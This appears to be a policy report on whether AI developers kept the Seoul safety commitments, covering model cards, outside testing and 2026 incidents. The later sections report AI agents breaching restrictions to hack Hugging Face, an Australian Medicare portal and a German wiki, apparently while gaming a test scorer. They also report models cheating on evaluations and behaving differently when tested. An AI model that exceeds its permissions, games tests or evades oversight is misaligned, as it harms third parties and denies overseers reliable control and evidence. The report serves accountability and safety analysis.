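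Other companies also had late or missing reports. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was close by (DeepMind has its headquarters in London).

### Google's replies

Google gave four answers over five months. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a spokesperson said in April that the company had completed internal evaluations before the release. The spokesperson didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, then said the company publishes a model card when an experimental model reaches its production launch. After the first card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

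Google went further in August, when a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The spokesperson also said that Google's models undergo rigorous checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the other testers.

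TIME established that Google gave the model to UK AISI only after its release on 25 March. Google's claim that UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5 is true, but the institute's work could not have informed the decision to release it in March. Nolan printed the same claim without this detail, and a reader of her article alone could easily have assumed that the institute tested the model before release.

### The government's answers

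A British member of Parliament had already asked ministers on 24 June whether the technology secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Clark (2025), in *Google*, replied on 2 July with the government's standard line that it expected signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was talking to developers about their frameworks. She also welcomed the attention to deception by AI models in Google's recent framework and the company's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

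A second question, tabled the same day, was harder to avoid because it asked what assessment the secretary of state had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave the same answer, word for word, on 7 July. Her answer that day about signatories in general differs only in leaving out Google, according to the text on Parallel Parliament.

None of the three answers includes a finding on whether Google had complied, so neither Google nor its critics can cite them as support. The government clearly preferred not to give a finding, since the institute belongs to Clark's department, which could have known whether and when the model had arrived. The framework Clark praised relates to commitments II to IV, while the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about testing and disclosure.

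### Whether an experimental release is a deployment

The Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", so Google had some room to argue that an experimental release didn't count. Doshi described such releases as limited rollouts to collect feedback and improve the model before launching it properly. Software companies often distinguish test versions from finished products this way. It would be hard to decide whether a trial with a few hundred invited users counted as deployment.

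Gemini 2.5 Pro is an easier case. Anyone could use it on the first day, and within days Google had offered it to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google said in a post on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model into more people's hands "asap". In early April, before any model card existed, The Decoder reported that Google had set prices for developers building the model into their own products. The paid version was labelled a "preview", but the experimental version was supposed to perform just as well.

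The critics are right that the release on 25 March was a deployment. Google's later paperwork also fits that reading. *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), the model card of 27 June, updates the model's "deployment status" for its general release and covers the experimental and preview versions in the same document. That suggests Google deployed the model in stages, starting in March. If a label such as "experimental" decided whether a release counted as deployment, a company could put off its duties forever by never calling a product finished.

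Showing that the experimental release was a deployment helps the critics less than they seem to expect. Commitment I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google says it made one. Commitments VII and VIII, on transparency, don't mention deployment. The "experimental" label would have helped Google most if it had released the model untested, which it denies.

### Whether Google assessed the risks first

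Google's documents do not make clear whether it ran the most important tests before release. In the model card of 16 April, Google wrote that evaluations "were held prior to release" and included tests under the Frontier Safety Framework in its list. In the 9 May version, it removed "prior to release" from that passage and explained that tests on the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had persuaded it that the new model would probably stay below every critical level.

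This reasoning depends on Google's early-warning thresholds, which it sets well below the corresponding critical levels. If a model stays under a warning threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Its rules therefore allow it to release a new model based on tests of the previous one. Google applied the same reasoning to the 6 May preview version, repeating some of the cybersecurity tests and relying on the March version's results for the other dangers.

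Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the warning threshold for cyberattacks. Neither model card gives the date of the tests, so it is unclear whether Google knew this before it released the model on 25 March. If it did, it judged the remaining margin sufficient, which its framework permits. If it found out afterwards, hundreds of millions of people already had a model whose cyber abilities Google hadn't fully measured.

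Google's best defence is that commitment I doesn't prescribe a method, so standard safety tests on the new model, together with an argument from its predecessor's results, are an assessment of some kind. The margin also worked as Google intended, since the model set off the early warning without reaching the critical level. But the text in AGORA's copy requires an assessment "before deploying that model or system", and "that model" is hard to read as including its predecessor. The cybersecurity result shows why it matters to assess the new model itself. The critics have the better reading, but they can't show when Google ran the tests, so they haven't proved an explicit breach of commitment I.

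The complaint about outside testing is easier to settle. Under commitment I, risk assessments "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate", which gives UK AISI no right to early access. UK AISI is also not part of Google's home government, which is American. A company that decides to leave outside tests until after release has not broken the letter of the commitment.

Testing after release still defeated much of the purpose, because an external result can inform the decision to release a model only if it arrives before the release, and UK AISI's could not. Google didn't tell TIME when the other testers had received the model. In its section on outside testing, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes tests only on the preview version of 6 May, which came six weeks after the public first had access to the model. One of the outside testers might have seen the March version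 early, but Google would have had good reason to say so.

This supports PauseAI's verdict on the spirit of commitment I, but for a different reason. PauseAI's background paper cites the late publication of the first report and its failure to mention external testers. Both are faults of publication, and a company that publishes late may still have tested on time. Google disclosed the better evidence only when it answered TIME's questions.

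### Whether the card was late

The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a model's safety report, either in commitment VII or in the preamble's promise of public reports. Its only deadline is for the safety framework, which Google had published.

Several press accounts made the promise sound stricter than it is. TIME and Nolan both wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" risk assessments as well as capabilities. The text applies those words only to capabilities, limitations and uses, which Google's first model card covered at least briefly. Commitment VII covers the results of risk assessments, with exceptions for danger and trade secrets. Google hasn't publicly cited either exception to explain the delay, and neither would fit well, because it published the results soon afterwards.

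Critics have a stronger case under the 2023 White House commitments, which require a report on each significant release, including its safety evaluations. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. That text has no deadline either, so on a strict reading Google kept this promise too, although its report came late.

A defender of Google could add that a rule requiring full reports on release day might make safety staff rush their tests or neglect more urgent work, and that an extra month might produce a better report. The public release also may not be the most dangerous moment if the company's own staff have already used the model for some time.

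These are reasons for a short, announced delay, but Google announced no delay before the release and explained its policy on experimental models only after reporters asked. A reader of the commitments would expect to learn about a model's risks around the time people start using it, because the information is most useful then. A company that intended to publish a month or two later could have said so when it signed. The delay therefore breached the spirit of commitment VII. The breach was fairly mild for the 22 days before the first card and more serious for the 34 days before the public learned anything about dangerous capabilities.

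### Whether Google explained the part played by outsiders

The critics' strongest argument rests on commitment VIII. Under it, a company must say whether outsiders help to assess its models, even if none do, and governments are the first outsiders listed. Commitment VII makes exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous information, but commitment VIII doesn't repeat them.

Google did not mention outsiders in its first model card. In the updated versions, it disclosed that "third party external testers" examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These testers cover chemistry, which Google's own open-ended tests did not. This partly explains how outsiders take part, but Google did not say whether any of them worked for a government, which reporters had asked directly weeks before. Google first confirmed UK AISI's role in its August statements, 157 days after the release.

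The commitment doesn't require a company to name each agency. Google could have met it by writing "A government institute tested this model after its release", and it is hard to see what commercial secret that would have revealed. The letter's third request, for the names of all testers and the exact dates of their tests, goes beyond what Google promised in Seoul. It would be a sensible addition, since the dates turned out to matter more than the names.

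Google can argue that commitment VIII describes a general process and doesn't require a new statement for every model, since the text refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", in the plural. Nolan and Kahn note that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, so outsiders could learn something about its usual practice. Because commitment VIII has no deadline, Google can also claim that it eventually supplied the explanation.

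This defence is weaker because people could not have worked out what happened in this case from Google's usual practice. Judging by the earlier models, they would have guessed that UK AISI took part, but could not have known that it received this one only after the release. A general explanation is also a poor excuse for declining to answer a specific question. On the most natural reading of commitment VIII, Google was in explicit breach from the release until it mentioned external testers on 28 April, and in partial breach from then until August. Someone who reads the commitment as applying only to a company's general process could reasonably conclude that Google kept it.

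Google's claim that it was fulfilling the commitments is fair regarding the publication date, unproven regarding Google's own tests, and weak regarding its account of outside testing. Google had fixed most of the omissions by the time its spokesperson made the claim in August. The only evidence that outsiders had pressed it to do so was in the newspapers and the letter.

### Other late or missing reports

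Other signatories had similar lapses the same year. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's first card. OpenAI also said it had tested the product rigorously before release. Kahn and Nolan found Meta's card for its Llama 4 model about as short as Google's.

OpenAI announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" and the company's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition of frontier AI supports this argument, though Google could not have used it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model in which its tests had found some risks below the level that would have prevented a release. Without a report,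 outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. OpenAI probably broke no Seoul commitment here, but the case shows how much a company can leave out when it decides which of its own models are at the frontier.

xAI's conduct with Grok 4 looks worse than Google's. It released the model in July 2025 and, according to TIME, had still published no safety report by 29 August, at least 29 days later. The missing deadline protects xAI as it protects Google, but only for as long as a report might still plausibly be on its way. A company that never publishes one has to defend its silence under commitments VII and VIII, and can't call it a delay.

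The parliamentarians asked Google for a timetable covering all its future models, but Google's replies in August didn't include one. We can't tell from Gemini 2.5 Pro whether Google was quicker with later generations, up to Gemini 4 Argon. We could answer most of the questions in this dispute if we knew three dates for each of those models: when the public gained access, when Google published its results on dangerous capabilities, and when the first outside tester received the model.

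## What outside testers are allowed to see

Outside testers can check some claims that readers of a company's documents have to take on trust, such as how good a model is at hacking or how well its safeguards work. They usually have less of a stake in the result than the developer, and some know more about weapons or cybersecurity than its staff. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave state evaluators' national security expertise as another reason for governments to run their own tests.

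Outside testers see only what the developer shows them. Since 2023, their access has varied between companies, and sometimes from one model to the next at the same company.

### Access since Bletchley

According to the chair's statement from Bletchley, which the UK government published, governments accepted a role in testing models "developed within their countries". On that wording, testing American models is mainly a matter for the American government, and Britain takes part by agreement.

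British ministers and officials described a firmer commitment. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs after the summit that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to UK Parliament records. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative at the summit, also gave evidence to MPs, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quotes him as saying that nine developers had agreed to work with governments to test models for the most extreme risks before release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted at the time that the agreement was non-binding.

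In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The committee said in its report of 28 May, a week after the Seoul summit, that this would be a major concern if true. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and state whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

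The committee wrote in its report that a refusal would go against the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. In its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it dropped the word "reported", and its chair, Greg Clark, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. The report's wording is safer, because the companies made no such promise in the summit chair's statement.

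Access had improved by 10 January 2025, when the committee published the government's response as its *1st Special Report* (2025). *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". One difficulty is that companies have to protect their technology while sharing it with a growing number of national institutes.

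UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). By October 2025 the total was over 30, according to a minister's answer to Parliament published on Parallel Parliament. The institute tests models both before and after release, so these totals don't show how often it got early access. It has no legal power to demand access to a model.

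The table lists seven prominent cases. The main sources are the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* and press reports, including The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Who disclosed this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Yes, with its American counterpart | UK AISI, November 2024 |
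| OpenAI o1 | Yes, with its American counterpart | UK AISI, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, only afterwards | TIME, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, an early version | UK AISI, November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave it access but did not release the model to the public | UK AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | Financial Times, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | British government, September 2026 |

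The Financial Times reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before launch but gave it to comparable American organisations. It described this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, but Google had already done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the decision had raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision. It may have had political reasons, because the American government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous version, Mythos 5, in June.

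Anthropic probably didn't break any Seoul commitment by leaving Britain out, because commitment I mentions only a company's home government as an evaluator, and commitment VIII doesn't require a company to justify excluding any other government. The practical loss could still be considerable, since UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

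Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because testers need no permission to examine them. For example, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese signatory Zhipu AI, and found that it and another Chinese model matched the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. But if testers have to wait until the weights are public, their warnings come too late to stop the release.

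### How an external evaluation works

UK AISI focuses on testing models likely to match or surpass the best available, and it has estimated their risk partly from the computing power used to train them. The developer decides whether to provide a model and which version to share. Until recently, outside testers often got the final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Google has named Apollo as one of Gemini's testers.

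Testers then have to work fast. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days with GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

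What testers can learn also depends on whether they can switch off the safeguards. A test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model. Testers need them off to find out what the model itself can do, and so what would happen if the safeguards failed. Commitment I covers both kinds of test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generally gets unusually deep access. Its *Incident Report* from August 2026 explains that it tests for misuse in cyberattacks with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. In 2025, AISI also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which helped it find weaknesses that the companies could then fix.

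Deep access also carries risks. During one of UK AISI's tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. A company might also reasonably worry about leaks or theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and matched different kinds of access with their risks. Security is a good reason to limit who gets the deepest access and how they store what they learn, but it does little to explain why SecureBio had four days instead of five.

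The field has no common rules for confidentiality and publication after the tests. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. In other cases, the public gets only the developer's summary in a system card, which may contain little about how the evaluator reached its results. The developer may also have input on the wording, as Anthropic did with METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

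The British government funds UK AISI. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products for free. METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

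These ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies before. Disclosing the ties at least lets readers take them into account.

### What UK AISI found in Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

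Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its results six days after the announcement.

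The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

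UK AISI also said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment, so the failure doesn't show that it would be unable to attack factories or power stations. The model's scores were still rising when it reached the institute's limit on computing power, so it could probably do better with more.

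For commitment I, UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence than a company's own score. An outside body used its own tests and found a large increase in a dangerous ability, and the public could read the result within a week. UK AISI didn't report when it received the model or whether its findings affected what Anthropic did. It compared Mythos Preview with other models but didn't judge it against the thresholds in Anthropic's framework.

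The post is also relevant to commitment VIII. Outsiders normally can't verify a company's claim that a government takes part in assessing its models, but here the government body itself confirmed it. Commitment VIII also covers the role of outsiders in judging whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, and UK AISI assessed neither in this evaluation.

UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra shows how an outside test can change the impression given by a company's own results. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6.3%.

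In OpenAI's own simulation of coding work, by contrast, Astra had received fewer serious flags than Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and safeguards were different. But someone who had read only OpenAI's summary would have thought Astra was simply better behaved than Sol.

UK AISI published this finding 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The institute had tested the model before the release, so OpenAI may have known the result when it decided to go ahead, but neither has publicly confirmed this. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders would need to know when the company received the result to judge whether it could have influenced the release.

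### What test results leave open

A model may behave differently in use than in tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are very informative beyond the settings researchers tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testing moves from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can affect the result.

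Models can also distort the tests. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. A good result on alignment is therefore less reassuring than it looks. This matters less when a model completes a difficult attack in a test, because it could not succeed without the ability.

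Testing still has value. Stosz considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has on the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat, they are not pursuing a goal far beyond the immediate task.

Apollo objects mainly to the timing. Tests of the final version miss the period when a company's own staff already use the model, and some of the most severe dangers could arise then. They also don't check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI partly answered this objection for Astra by adding an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, but OpenAI runs that evaluation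 itself.

Apollo has an interest here, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating. The Seoul text also supports the argument, because Commitment I covers risks throughout a model's life, and testers who get only a few days with a finished model can't tell whether the company assessed those risks during training.

Even testers who find something alarming usually can't do much about it. UK AISI has said that it will not designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so companies that mention its tests can't claim its approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht,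 2026) that outside tests can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a requirement to fix what testers find.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Embedded evaluators could observe a model during training and speak directly to staff, which would address much of Apollo's objection.

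Anthropic named its first partner six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

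The choice of Accenture raised a conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay the firm directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic set out its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), writing that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass that test because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would fail the test in the evaluators' open letter. The evaluators' test is better, because a firm can have good reason to please an important client without depending on it.

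METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, looks more independent. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. The main exceptions are customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak to competitors, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share those details when the need is serious enough.

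METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require METR to remove only passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed text. This clearly improves on the Opus 5.5 arrangement.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In early October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators embedded at OpenAI may learn less from staff than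 their formal access suggests.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because they didn't provide employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord from late September and didn't mention the earlier pledge. He thought OpenAI had plausibly kept the accord, and he hoped this first phase would lead to fuller access.

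### Whether outside testing demonstrates compliance

Companies have used outside testing to support broad claims. In 2025, Google mentioned UK AISI's work when it said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments. Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments".

The evaluators describe their work so far in much more modest terms. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic complied with any of its thresholds when it tested Opus 5.5. SecureBio had less than a week with Astra. UK AISI measures dangerous abilities and weaknesses in safeguards, and leaves companies to decide whether to release their models. These tests are good evidence that companies let some outsiders assess some models, as commitment I envisages. They also help the public check what companies disclose under commitment VIII, but they are weak evidence of whether companies keep commitments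 II to IV.

Anthropic's claim about embedded evaluators is more plausible because it concerns what they could do with wider access. To check commitment IV, an evaluator would need to know how close a model came to a threshold and why the company accepted the remaining risk. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys its models. If METR's team can do this in practice, it could report publicly whether Anthropic followed its framework for a particular release.

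## Incidents, crossed thresholds and halted releases

In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into other organisations' computer systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were running them internally. OpenAI also released the first model it placed in its highest risk category for cyberattacks, and reportedly shelved that model's successor. These events show what companies did when a safeguard failed or a model crossed a threshold, which safety frameworks and test scores can't show.

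The Seoul text doesn't explicitly require companies to report incidents, though some newer laws do. In the preamble, companies promise to share information but don't specify with whom or how soon. Commitment VII, which covers how a company implements the first six, doesn't mention accidents. A company that reports a break-in three months after it happens therefore hasn't missed any deadline in the text.

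An incident can still be evidence about commitment I, on assessing risks throughout a model's life, and commitment III, on measures to keep risk down. Silence about an incident is also hard to reconcile with commitment VII. If a company describes its safeguards in public and then learns that they failed, that description is misleading until the company corrects it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

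Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the next day staff connected it to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, only one day after it understood what had happened. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

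But staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI writes in its technical report that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

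OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

For commitment I, the missed warning signs matter more than the quick announcement. The commitment requires assessment during training only "as appropriate", but it is hard to argue that a closer look would be inappropriate once staff have seen agents get round their restrictions. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on its public products, which it believes would have stopped the attack. Measuring a model's full abilities requires switching safeguards off, but this made it more important to isolate the test.

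### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. About 1,200 agents had been in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but took part anyway.

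OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR, which investigated it, gave a slightly different explanation, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test's automatic scorer operated. This matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the cause METR identified.

However, METR couldn't examine what OpenAI knew or why it didn't stop earlier, which matter most for judging compliance. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the activity in May, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so the public can rely only on the company's account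 of how staff handled the alert of 27 June.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also discloses that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

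Fortune (2026) reported criticism that OpenAI had set the terms of the review itself and allowed only a few days on site. Both points are accurate, but OpenAI originally offered two days, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The review produced good evidence about the agents' behavior but almost none about the company's conduct.

### The Australian Medicare portal

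On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. On 23 November, a minister tabled in parliament the documents on which Information Age based *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They make this the best-documented delay of the year.

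OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all".

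OpenAI deserves some credit for looking, since the Australian government had not noticed the breach. But the 29 days between recording the breach and sending the email are hard to justify. The website was still vulnerable during that time, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. The agency took the site offline on 15 September, the same day it confirmed the problem.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The agency rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Australians learned about the breach on 24 September, and OpenAI was not solely responsible for the last two weeks of the delay.

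Even so, the 83-day gap between the breach and the email did not break any explicit Seoul commitment. The text gives no special standing to a government whose systems an agent has entered, unless it is also the company's home government.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported the next day. As with OpenAI, the failure occurred in the company's own tests of a dangerous ability, so it bears on commitments I and III. Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk, partly because of incidents like these. A risk assessment should change in response to such incidents, but this change came after the models had done the damage.

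The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported similar incidents months after they happened. Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, but Meta did, so Meta's delay raises a question about its compliance with commitment VII.

Google isn't on that list, but it may still have had incidents that year. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. That count shows the problem is widespread in the industry, but it is little help in judging how promptly Google tells the people affected.

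### How long disclosure took

OpenAI was slowest to disclose behaviour that it did not class as a security breach. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already made public, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

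On 16 September OpenAI published its own reporting framework, along with six incident reports. The earliest incident was from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

| Incident | From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Staff notice early signs, late May | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | About 8 weeks |
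| Hugging Face | Monitoring alert, 27 June | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 24 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | 83 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI has recorded the breach, 12 August | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | 29 days |
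| Medicare portal | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | Australia tells the public, 24 September | 14 days |
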